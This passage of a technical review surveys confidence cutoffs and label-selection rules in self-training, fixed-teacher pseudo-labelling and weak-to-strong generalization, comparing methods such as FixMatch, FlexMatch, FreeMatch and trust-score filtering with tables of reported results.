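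3. Take the class that wins the most votes as the pseudo-label.
4. Within each predicted class, draw texts at random, favoring those with low uncertainty, until there are 4,096 in all.
5. Train on the selected texts, with more emphasis on those whose predictions vary little, and return to step 2.

The uncertainty score is

score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the 30 predictions

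Suppose a review gets a probability of 0.70 for "positive" on every pass. The entropy of the average prediction then equals the average entropy of the single predictions, so the score is 0. Another review also averages 0.70, but it gets nearly 1 on 21 passes and nearly 0 on the other 9. Each single prediction has almost no entropy, so the score is about 0.61. A confidence cutoff on the average probability would treat the two reviews alike.

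The method draws texts with probability proportional to 1 minus the score, so the first review is about 2.6 times as likely to enter training as the second. This preference is mild. With two classes, the text whose predictions vary most across passes is still about 31% as likely to be drawn as the one whose predictions vary least. A low score means only that the passes agree, so a review with a probability of 0.51 on every pass counts as one of the easiest.

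These are the accuracies with 30 labels per class for training and another 30 for validation. SST-2 contains short excerpts from movie reviews, IMDb contains full movie reviews, and Elec contains reviews of electronics. Plain self-training chooses its texts at random.

| Dataset | Labels only | UDA | Plain self-training | Uncertainty-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.79% | 83.58% | 84.81% | 88.19% |
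| IMDb | 73.03% | 89.30% | 78.97% | 89.21% |
| Elec | 82.92% | 89.64% | 89.92% | 91.27% |
| AG News | 80.74% | 85.92% | 84.62% | 87.74% |
| DBpedia | 97.77% | 96.88% | 98.39% | 98.57% |
| Average | 80.85% | 89.06% | 87.34% | 91.00% |

The new method has the best average, but Mukherjee and Awadallah had to run UDA with smaller batches and shorter texts than the original version used, which lowered UDA's results.

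Mukherjee and Awadallah's ablation casts doubt on how much the selection itself contributes. When they favored the most uncertain texts instead of the most certain ones, average accuracy was still 90.02%, only a point below the normal version and well above the 87.34% for random selection. Since both preferences beat random selection, most of the gain probably comes from what the two versions share, such as drawing texts class by class and emphasizing the steady predictions. Removing the class-by-class drawing lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and removing the emphasis lowered it by 1.0. They did not test random selection with these other parts in place, which would have settled the question.

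### Continued pretraining as a rival

Unlabeled text can also help without pseudo-labels. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict words hidden in the task's own texts before it is fine-tuned on the labels. The targets are the actual words, so the model cannot reinforce its own wrong labels, and there is no cutoff to choose.

*Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models* (Shi, Tonolini and colleagues, 2023) compared this with five self-training methods, all starting from RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. Four of the methods select pseudo-labels with a cutoff or a loss limit. The fifth, VAT, trains the model to keep its predictions stable under small perturbations and uses no pseudo-labels. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over classes and five runs. Yahoo is a set of questions on ten topics.

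| Dataset and labels | Labels only | VAT | FixMatch | Dash | FlexMatch | AdaMatch | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, 20 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| IMDb, 100 | 88.7 | 92.0 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 94.7 | 90.9 |
| SST-2, 40 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 37.3 | 38.2 | 40.6 | 42.6 | 82.6 |
| SST-2, 100 | 84.0 | 86.2 | 66.4 | 73.3 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 85.4 |
| AG News, 40 | 84.6 | 87.5 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
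| AG News, 200 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| Amazon, 250 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 58.4 |
| Amazon, 1,000 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 59.3 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Yahoo, 500 | 65.4 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
| Yahoo, 2,000 | 68.5 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.5 |

On IMDb, the cutoff methods score close to the 93.9 of a model trained on every label, but on SST-2 with 40 labels they score far below a model trained without the unlabeled text. A model that assigns every text to the same class scores 33, and the cutoff methods had apparently come close to doing that. Shi and colleagues call a score of 33 random guessing, but guessing between two equally common classes would score about 50.

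Adaptive rules reduced the failure only slightly. Lowering the cutoff for a neglected class has no effect once the model has stopped predicting that class. VAT did not collapse, which suggests that the pseudo-labels caused the failure.

More unlabeled text can make the collapse worse. With four labels on IMDb, FlexMatch scored 57.3 with 10 unlabeled reviews and 33.4 with 500. On the Amazon reviews, self-training needed more unlabeled text to beat labeled-only training when there were more labels. It needed about 5,000 unlabeled texts with 100 labels and about 100,000 with 10,000 labels. In the settings with little unlabeled text that Shi and colleagues examined, continued pretraining never did worse than labeled-only training.

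Unlabeled text from a different source was even more harmful. With 100 labeled examples from SST-2 and unlabeled reviews from IMDb, FlexMatch dropped from 83.0 to 46.7 and AdaMatch from 83.1 to 49.2, while continued pretraining rose from 85.4 to 88.5. When the labels came from one dataset and the unlabeled and test texts came from the other, FlexMatch and AdaMatch fell to 33, even though Berthelot and colleagues designed AdaMatch mainly for such shifts.

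On AG News, RoBERTa scored 84.6 with 40 labels and no unlabeled text, about the same as the 84.5% accuracy Chen and colleagues got with FlexMatch. The models and labeled texts differ, but the similarity shows why their comparison should include a model trained only on labeled text.

Continued pretraining and self-training on unlabeled text can also work together. Mukherjee and Awadallah continued BERT's pretraining on the task's text before all of their experiments, including the labeled-only ones, and self-training still improved results by up to ten points on average. Their plain self-training did not collapse on SST-2 with 60 labels. Continued pretraining may have prevented a collapse, but their method also trained in rounds and did not use back-translation, so the cause is uncertain.

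### Language models that label their own data

Larger language models can write answers as well as choose classes, so we can measure their confidence in several ways. One is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Another is agreement, the share of sampled answers that reach the same conclusion. A third is to ask the model how sure it is. The methods below use the first two or a separate check.

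*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) shows how overconfidence can make a fixed probability cutoff ineffective. On 600 multiple-choice questions, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had an average confidence of 0.963 but answered only 57.3% correctly. Its confidence was at least 0.999999 on 283 of the questions. FixMatch's cutoff of 0.95 would filter out very few of these answers. However, the most confident fifth of the answers were 86.7% correct, so keeping a top percentile would select much better labels than using a fixed cutoff.

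Sumit and colleagues then trained the model for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 other questions. Accuracy on the test questions barely changed, at 56.7%, but only 80.0% of the most confident fifth of answers were now correct. In one further run, they kept only the more confident half of the answers in each round. Measured from a calibrated start, confidence ended 4.6 points above accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below when they kept a random half. They treat this single run as a warning, but there is a reason to expect this result.

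Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Training on the first answer raises its score with a strength of 0.2, and training on the second lowers the first answer's score with a strength of 0.8. If the model samples both answers in proportion to their probabilities, the two effects cancel on average (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8), so training has no systematic tendency to raise confidence. Keeping only the confident answers removes the lowering effect. A classifier's pseudo-labels also lack this effect because they are always the most probable class.

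*AutoMalDesc* (2025) applies a probability cutoff of 0.90 to pseudo-labels from a language model fine-tuned on a small labeled set. The model labels 157,126 computer scripts as malicious or harmless, and several filters, the last of which is the cutoff, leave 101,277 examples. Most of the probabilities lie close to 1, and the paper warns that other tasks may need a different cutoff.

In *MILES* (2026), which uses GPT-4.1-mini, the answers that pass an agreement filter are more accurate than the full set on every benchmark. On a set of competition math problems, *MILES* also used the true solutions to remove the wrong answers that had passed the filter, but the results were about the same, probably because less material remained. The method trains small components that choose stored instructions, so this finding may not hold for training the language model itself. It resembles a result from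 speech recognition with a separate teacher, where *StreamHear* (2026) found that dropping low-confidence labels never beat keeping them all.

Agreement among sampled answers is also informative only if the answers can vary. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) sampled seven answers per example from a small model that handles images and text, applied a confidence threshold of 0.5, and trained on the consensus, but accuracy fell. The paper suggests that a small model produces nearly identical answers, so the consensus reflects its biases and each round amplifies them.

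*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reverses the usual cutoff by discarding the questions with full agreement. The model writes its own questions, and the method first discards those whose answer changes with the wording or that the model cannot answer again without knowing what the question's writer intended. It then discards every question on which all sampled answers agree with the proposed one, because the model has little left to learn from it. For example, it discards a question if eight out of eight answers agree but keeps it if six do.

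This conflicts with FixMatch less than it seems to, because FixMatch uses strong augmentation to make confidently classified images hard again. Without an equivalent for text, training on a confident pseudo-label may not improve the model, even when the label is correct.

Other methods don't rely on the model that produced the answers to judge them. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) argues that both probabilities and agreement can be unstable and overconfident in large language models, and trains a separate classifier to recognize correct reasoning. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) filters labels that mark AI agents' attempts at a task as failures. It uses human-labeled examples to set the filter so that, with high probability, at most 10% of the accepted labels are wrong. In six tests, the actual error rate was between 0% and 4.1%. As with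 Vishwakarma and colleagues' method for images, the guarantee depends on human labels that the model never trains on, and it limits errors among the accepted labels but not the harm to the model from losing the rejected ones.

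## What each cutoff rule does when the labels come from a fixed, separate model

The rules described so far mostly take their statistics from the model being trained. This section assumes that a fixed teacher supplies the pseudo-labels instead. Each rule then uses the teacher's prediction for a weakly augmented example wherever it used the student's, and the student still learns to predict the label from the strongly augmented version. The papers behind the rules describe self-training, so the consequences below for each rule are calculations from their formulas, not experimental results.

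### Filters that stop moving

With a fixed teacher, FixMatch keeps the same labels in every epoch. A label with a confidence of 0.90 always fails the 0.95 cutoff. If the teacher labels a new random augmentation each time, examples near the cutoff may pass in some epochs and fail in others, but the share that passes doesn't trend up or down. In the invented eight-item batch, the student trains on the same three As in every epoch and never on a B or a C.

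The automatic curriculum also disappears. Normally, the share of labels that pass the cutoff grows during training, which raises the weight of the unlabeled loss. Here the share stays at 3/8. Training on only the three kept items, with w multiplied by 3/8, would give the same loss.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, filter labels once in this way to train a model that outlines cell nuclei in brain images. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation model, supplies the outlines used as labels. Fixed rules then remove outlines with known types of mistake, namely duplicates and outlines that merge several nuclei, rather than those with low confidence.

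With a fixed teacher, Curriculum Labeling gives the same result, apart from randomness, as training once on every label. Its earlier rounds affect the final model only through the labels, and a fixed teacher's labels never change, so the first four rounds have no effect.

FlexMatch's counts of confident predictions stop changing once every example has been sampled. In the earlier example with 10,000 items (3,200 confident As, 2,400 Bs and 1,600 Cs), the warm-up would end after 96% of the first pass, or about 22 steps with 448 unlabeled examples per batch. The cutoffs would then stay at 0.95 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.317 for C. Zhang and colleagues expect all cutoffs to approach τ as the model learns every class, but here that can happen only if the teacher's counts are nearly equal from the start.

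A teacher that makes few confident predictions can permanently disable the filter. If it makes only 4,000, with 2,000 of them for A, the 6,000 unused items always outnumber the largest class, so the warm-up never ends. The highest cutoff stays at 0.19, and every label passes. In self-training, the warm-up would end as the learner became more confident.

### FreeMatch's cutoff rises on a clock

Suppose there are two classes and the teacher's average confidence is 0.85. FreeMatch's global cutoff starts at 1/2 and moves toward that average. If every batch has the same average, the cutoff after t steps is

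τ(t) = 0.85 − 0.35 · λᵗ

where λ is the decay constant of the moving average.

| Step | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 | λ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With λ at 0.999, the cutoff reaches 0.72 after 1,000 steps and 0.85 after 5,000. The formula doesn't depend on the student, so the cutoff would rise in the same way even if the student's learning rate were zero. Wang and colleagues wanted a similar steady rise, but as a response to learning.

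In a run of a million steps, the cutoff rises only during the first 0.5%, so the rule is practically a fixed cutoff at the teacher's average confidence. The rise matters more in a short fine-tuning run. If the teacher's confidences are spread evenly between 0.70 and 1, the cutoff of 0.72 at step 1,000 admits 93% of the labels, while a cutoff at the average, 0.85, would admit half. How strictly the rule filters in a short run therefore depends on the run's length and on λ, neither of which is related to label quality.

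The class-wise factors settle in the same way. If the teacher's average probabilities for two classes are 0.60 and 0.40, their cutoffs end at 0.85 and 0.57, and the less frequently predicted class permanently keeps the lower cutoff.

### Constant weights, and rules that still respond to the student

Once SoftMatch's mean and variance have settled, it gives each item a constant weight. In the eight-item batch, before alignment and with the full variance, the item wrongly labeled A with confidence 0.78 gets a weight of 0.99 in every epoch, and the item correctly labeled C with confidence 0.62 gets 0.59.

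Two rules still depend on the student because they use its prediction for the strongly augmented example. Dash computes its loss from that prediction, so after its lenient start it drops teacher labels to which the student assigns low probability. FullMatch excludes all but the top k classes, and it sets k from where the teacher's class ranks in the student's prediction. As the student's predictions come to match the teacher's labels, k falls and FullMatch excludes more classes, whether or not those labels are correct.

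| Rule | Effect with a fixed teacher | Does selection still respond to the student? |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | Filters the data once | No |
| Curriculum Labeling | Ends with one training run on every label | No |
| FlexMatch | Keeps its class-wise cutoffs constant after the first pass | No |
| FreeMatch | Approaches the teacher's averages on a clock | No |
| SoftMatch | Gives each label a constant weight | No |
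| UPS | Repeats the same positive and negative labels each round | No |
| AdaMatch | Sets the cutoff at 0.9 times average confidence on labeled data | Only if that confidence is the student's |
| Dash | Keeps labels that the student finds probable | Yes |
| FullMatch | Excludes more classes as the two models agree more | Yes |

### Errors that grow and errors that repeat

In self-training, a wrong label can reinforce itself through confirmation bias. Feedback also spreads corrections, because when the learner corrects a prediction, its later labels for that example, and often for similar ones, become correct too.

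If a fixed teacher labels a photograph of a dog "cat", the student's target is "cat" in every epoch, with the same confidence. The student's training can't correct that label or spread the error to the teacher's other labels. The danger is that the student learns to imitate the error.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compares the two processes directly. A trained image classifier, the student, receives unlabeled, distorted images and keeps training on a teacher's predictions for them. The teacher is either a moving average of the student or a frozen copy of the original model. The images come from ImageNet-C, which contains distorted ImageNet photographs, and CCC, a longer sequence of changing distortions. The table gives the student's accuracy with a loss that rewards agreement with the teacher.

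| Teacher | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times over | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Moving average of the student | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Frozen copy | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |

On the short sequence, the two teachers look almost equally good. The accumulated errors show up only when the sequence is repeated. Sójka and colleagues also tracked the images that the original model classified correctly and the adapted model got wrong. Across four methods, the average share of these images stayed stable with frozen teachers but rose in most experiments with averaged teachers.

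The danger is smaller in ordinary semi-supervised learning than in these experiments, because human labels in every batch correct the learner. The frozen teacher also has the same architecture as the student, so the results don't show what happens with a weaker supervisor.

### When a student doesn't copy its teacher's mistakes

A student that fitted every label perfectly would repeat the teacher's errors and be only as accurate as the teacher. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains when a student does better than its teacher. The analysis assumes that the teacher's mistakes are a fixed function of the input, as they are here, and that the teacher may leave some inputs unlabeled.

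Their argument rests on neighbors, such as a sentence and its paraphrases. If a wrongly labeled example has many correctly labeled neighbors, and the student tends to give neighbors the same class, it can't reproduce the wrong label without also making mistakes on the correct ones. For a student that treats neighbors alike everywhere, and under further conditions on its fit to the labels, their first theorem simplifies to

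student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher's labels + α · (1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the share of the teacher's labels that are wrong, and within each class that share must be below one half. The expansion constant c is larger when sets of correctly labeled examples have more wrongly labeled neighbors. If c is large enough, the last term is negative and the student's error can be lower than α.

Lang and colleagues tested this on movie reviews with a crude teacher. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. If the counts are equal, it gives no label. The student is a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. The bounds come from a tighter version of the theorem, and the student's errors are the worst of five runs.

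| Reviews that received a label | Teacher's error | c | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most mistakes on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones, and the theory distinguished the two cases. The test covers only one task, and the search for c is a heuristic that can miss the worst case. The choice of student also matters, because a classifier that only counts words could copy the rule exactly and correct none of its mistakes.

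The second part of the theory is more useful for cutoffs, because discarding a label is equivalent to the teacher not giving one. Lang and colleagues prove that a student can do well on unlabeled examples that have enough labeled neighbors. On reviews with no label, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. The student may therefore still classify a discarded example correctly if similar labeled examples remain. But if a strict cutoff removes every C, as in the eight-item batch, the student has no labeled examples from which to learn that class.

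An earlier theory of self-training by Wei and colleagues also relies on neighbors, so this kind of correction doesn't require the teacher to be a copy of the student. According to Lang and colleagues, adapting that theory directly to weak supervision requires labels for at least two-thirds of the data. FixMatch's cutoff would often keep a smaller share than that.

### The student's training time still matters

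In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study how a student learns from a fixed teacher's labels. Their artificial images contain easy features, hard features or both. The teacher is a linear network that can use only the easy features, but it correctly labels most images that contain both kinds, and the student learns the hard features from those images. The mechanism is similar to the one in Li and colleagues' theory of FixMatch, where a network labels images by one feature and learns a second. This benefit can therefore remain when the labels come from a separate, fixed teacher instead of the network itself.

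Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, there is an early point at which the student predicts the true class of every training example, including those the teacher mislabeled. In their experiment with 20,000 examples, the student's test accuracy came close to 100%, compared with 85.1% for the teacher. The student's accuracy then fell as it continued to fit the teacher's labels, a decline they observed but did not prove.

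They attribute this to wrong labels gaining influence as training proceeds. With cross-entropy, each label pulls on the student with a strength of 1 minus the probability the student already gives it. Once the student gives correct labels a probability of 0.99 and a wrong label 0.01, the wrong label pulls as hard as 99 correct ones.

On altered images of handwritten digits, the student's gain over its teacher was 2.4 points with 1,000 examples and 0.7 with 2,500. Results varied by one to three points between runs, so this is weak evidence that the gain shrinks with more data, as predicted.

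If the early phase exists in a real task, a limit on the student's loss, as in Dash, could then remove the incorrect labels and no others. A cutoff on the teacher's confidence cannot use the student's loss. But Dash admits every example for its first ten epochs, and by the end of them the student may already have learned the teacher's mistakes.

### Two assumptions that survive and two that fail

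A cutoff still needs correct labels to have higher confidence than wrong ones, but the confidence now comes from the teacher. This is easier to check than in self-training because the labels don't change, so a person can inspect a random sample once and use the result for the whole run. If 20 of 200 inspected labels are wrong, the error rate is about 10%, plus or minus four points. In self-training, the learner's pseudo-labels keep changing, so the same estimate would be out of date within a few epochs.

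Filtering must also leave enough data, and this requirement is stricter with a fixed labeling model because a discarded label is never restored. Keeping some correct labels in each class, and in each region of similar examples, matters more than the total number kept.

With a fixed teacher, FlexMatch's counts and FreeMatch's averages describe the teacher rather than the student's learning status, so a low cutoff for a class means that the teacher rarely predicts it. That may be a reason for more caution with that class, because the teacher will not improve and correct the labels that the low cutoff admits.

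The labels don't improve as the student trains, so the main argument for changing a cutoff over time, that later labels will be better, doesn't apply. A schedule can still control the order in which the student trains on the labels, and order may matter if the student learns the labels' mistakes late in training, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments. This is a different reason for a changing cutoff from the one behind FreeMatch or Curriculum Labeling.

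Even a good confidence ranking doesn't settle which labels help a given student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study linear students that learn numerical targets. In the simplest case, the student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest:

gain over the teacher = squared error filtered out − error that the student would make even with perfect labels

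The proof uses two situations with identical inputs and teacher outputs but different true targets. Training on one teacher's labels increases the squared error by 1 in the first and reduces it by 3 in the second. No calculation from the unlabeled data can distinguish the two situations, but a few human labels can. The result doesn't cover classifiers with cutoffs, but it suggests that a teacher's average confidence is a poor basis for deciding how much a student should learn from it.

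More unlabeled data may not help either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, within its framework, training on weak labels does not converge to the true answer no matter how much data there is.

### Putting the student back into the rule

All this assumes that the rule depends only on the teacher and that the teacher never changes. Relaxing either condition brings back some feedback.

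The smallest change is to keep the teacher's labels but measure learning status from the student's predictions. FlexMatch could count the student's confident predictions, and FreeMatch could average the student's confidence. The cutoffs would then move with training again. The student's early mistakes would affect which labels it sees next, but not the labels themselves. However, a student that has learned to imitate a mistake becomes confident in it, which raises its measured learning status. The student's and teacher's confidence scores can also be on different scales. If an overconfident student averages 0.98 and the teacher never exceeds 0.95, FreeMatch's global cutoff would reject every label before the class-wise factors lowered it.

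Another option is to replace the teacher in rounds. In Noisy Student, a self-training method for image classification, a trained student becomes the teacher and labels the data for the next student. The labels can then improve, and the cutoff statistics update once per round. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports gains that compound over such a chain when a learned filter removes doubtful labels. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) also uses its students as teachers, and for the next round it chooses data on which the student and the older models disagree.

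An invented example shows why the gains may run out. Suppose each student inherits 60% of its teacher's errors and adds new errors on 4% of the data. Starting from a 20% error rate, successive students reach 16%, 13.6% and 12.2%, and the rate levels off at 10%. The surviving errors are also the easiest to imitate, so the inherited share may rise from round to round. Sójka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Furlanello and colleagues in which replacing the teacher with its student brought gains only up to the third repetition. A student that becomes the teacher may also be more confident in an inherited mistake than the original teacher was, which would make a cutoff less likely to filter it out.

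Averaging the student's weights updates the teacher continuously. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, describe a "virtuous feedback cycle" in which teacher and student improve each other. On SVHN with 250 labels, Mean Teacher's error was 4.35%, compared with 9.69% when the student learned from its own current predictions. Without the averaged teacher, the student also learned more slowly and began to overfit earlier.

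But an average only delays errors. Expanding the moving-average formula shows how much of any one update to the student has reached the teacher after k further steps:

share = 1 − mᵏ⁺¹

With m at 0.999, the averaged teacher absorbs half of a student update after about 700 steps and 99% after about 4,600, whether the update is harmful or useful. *Dual Student* (2019) makes the related objection that, as training converges, the teacher becomes nearly identical to the student and has little new to teach it.

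The feedback can still improve accuracy. With CoTTA, one of the methods that Sójka and colleagues tested, the averaged teacher gave 52.8% accuracy over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, while the frozen one gave only 35.4% because it kept the student too close to the original model. Over 100 repetitions, however, even a teacher that averaged more slowly gave much lower accuracy than the frozen one.

Averaging parameters also requires two networks of the same shape, so it can't be used when a small model supervises a large one. Their predictions can be averaged instead. If the weak supervisor gives "cat" a probability of 0.78 and the student gives it 0.10, an equal mixture gives 0.44, which changes the label if there are only two classes. The student's prediction can therefore change the supervisor's label, whether or not the student is right.

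## Experiments that filter or weight labels from a weaker or outside model

Research on strong students with weak supervisors builds on a design from Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the person:

1. Fine-tune a small language model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
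2. Let it label new examples, and fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They then measured how far the student got from the supervisor's accuracy toward the ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student 78% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 40% of the gap.

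Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and found that students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 two-class language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost zero to above 40%, and was lower when the student was much larger than the supervisor. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

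The measure doesn't compare the student with the same model before training, so a student can recover part of the gap even if the weak labels made it less accurate. On chess, some students with much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model without fine-tuning.

### A loss that lets the student disagree

The students also reproduced their supervisors' mistakes. Their predictions matched the supervisors' labels more often than those labels were correct. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy could rise and then fall within a single pass through the data. Using true labels to choose when to stop training would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap on the language tasks.

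To reduce this copying, Burns and colleagues added a loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated some of these experiments, writes the combined target for a two-class task as

target = (1 − α) · supervisor's probability + α · student's hard prediction

The hard prediction is 1 if the student's probability exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. EleutherAI set α to 0.5 and t to the median of the student's last 32 predictions. Suppose the supervisor gives "positive" a probability of 0.70, the student gives it 0.20 and the median is 0.50. The hard prediction is 0, so the target is 0.35 and the more likely label changes from "positive" to "negative".

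This threshold determines which class the student's prediction counts as and keeps every example in training, whereas FixMatch's τ excludes low-confidence examples. Setting it at the median counts about half of the predictions as positive, which suits tasks with balanced classes and makes it harder for the student to reinforce one class across all examples. In that respect it resembles distribution alignment more than a confidence cutoff. Like self-training, the loss uses the student's own pseudo-labels, so it also risks confirmation bias.

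The added loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The student's predictions matched the supervisor's labels less often, mainly on examples the supervisor had got wrong. Smaller students did slightly worse with the added loss than with plain training. Burns and colleagues checked results against true labels many times while developing their methods, but kept the largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

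EleutherAI tested smaller models, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student, and found only weak evidence that the added loss helps. It helped on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at roughly this size, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result.

### Dropping the labels that the student disputes

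EleutherAI also tried selecting examples. In one version, the student trained only on examples it was still unsure about, the reverse of FixMatch's rule. This was not convincingly better than training on all the examples.

In another version, EleutherAI tried to detect wrong labels. It fitted simple classifiers to the strong model's internal representations, using the supervisor's labels as targets, and dropped the 10% of examples on which a classifier disagreed most with the supervisor. Students trained on the rest generally did worse than students trained on all the supervisor's labels, as did students trained on the classifiers' labels instead.

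Removing 10% of the data can't make the remaining labels much more accurate unless the filter is very accurate. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the filter drops only wrong ones, the share of correct labels rises from 80% to 89%. If only 30% of the dropped labels are wrong, the share rises to 81%, and most of the examples lost were correctly labeled. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks, but warns that larger models could behave differently.

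These filters relied on the student's representations, whereas filtering by the supervisor's confidence depends on how well calibrated the supervisor is. The supervisor's calibration also matters without a filter. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and calibration, and concludes that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated. It also advises against training the student for too long on weak labels.

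### Predicting which labels are correct

*Trust Functions* replaces the teacher's confidence with a learned estimate of whether each label is correct. It bases this estimate on the list of numbers that a language model's last layer produces at the end of the teacher's answer. These numbers reflect both the question and the answer.

1. The teacher answers questions that already have true labels.
2. A small network learns to predict from the teacher's internal numbers whether each answer is right. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the trust score.
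3. The teacher answers new, unlabeled questions, and the network scores those answers.
4. The student trains on the n answers with the highest scores.

The paper compares this with other ways of choosing n labels, including random choice, the teacher's confidence (the average log-probability of its answer), the confidence score it outputs when prompted for one, agreement between two teachers, and true labels. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the pairs, with multiple-choice figures averaged over five datasets.

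| Task | Teacher → student | Untrained | Random | Teacher confidence | Trust score | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | OLMo2-1B → 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Math (AIME) | Qwen3-1.7B → 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Math (MATH) | Gemma3-1B → Llama3.1-8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
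| Chess | OLMo2-1B → 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B → 4B | 0 | 27.0 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

(The untrained models score 0 on chess largely because they often fail to write a valid move, so part of what any training adds is the answer format.)

Selecting labels by teacher confidence worked poorly outside chess. On the multiple-choice tasks, it never beat random selection by more than 0.4 points for any of the eight students. On the MATH test, training on the labels with the highest confidence lowered the student's accuracy, whereas training on the labels with the highest trust brought it close to the accuracy reached with true labels.

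Part of the problem was how the teacher was prompted. When the prompt began with five worked examples, selecting by confidence gave 77.9% for the OLMo2-13B student and came within 0.6 points of selecting by trust score for all five Qwen students. With those examples in the prompt, confidence can therefore be a much better filter than the table suggests.

The paper measures recovery from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the teacher's, so it doesn't count accuracy the student already had, as Burns and colleagues' measure does. In the multiple-choice test with OLMo2-7B as student, the teacher scored 43.1%, the untrained student 65.1%, and the student trained on true labels 73.8%. Random weak labels raised the student to 69.3%. By the older measure, that recovers 85% of the gap between the teacher and the student trained on true labels, but the untrained student already recovers 72%.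 Measured from the untrained student, random weak labels recovered 48% of the gap and trusted ones 99%.

Every method trained on the same number of labels, so the comparison tests which labels to choose. It doesn't include a student trained on all the teacher's labels, so it can't show whether discarding some of them helped.

### How good is the predictor?

For multiple choice, the trust network was trained on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and then scored answers on the five target datasets without further training. With the smallest Qwen teacher, it ranked a correct label above a wrong one (50% is chance) 99.8% of the time on ARC-Challenge, 99.7% on ARC-Easy and 100.0% on OpenBookQA, but 85.1% on SciQ and 76.1% on SocialIQA.

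The first three figures are surprisingly high. This teacher answered only 38.6% of OpenBookQA questions correctly, yet its internal state seemed to show without error which of its answers were correct. The paper attributes the strong transfer to the size of MMLU. Overlap between the labeled MMLU questions and the target datasets could also explain it, because the network would then have learned some of the answers in advance.

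The datasets with lower ranking scores are therefore safer to rely on. On SciQ and SocialIQA, choosing labels by trust beat random choice by an average of 1.3 points over the eight students, while choosing by confidence beat it by 0.3. On the other three datasets, choosing by trust beat random choice by 3.2 points. For OLMo2-13B, OpenBookQA accounts for four-fifths of the difference between labels chosen by trust and labels chosen at random.

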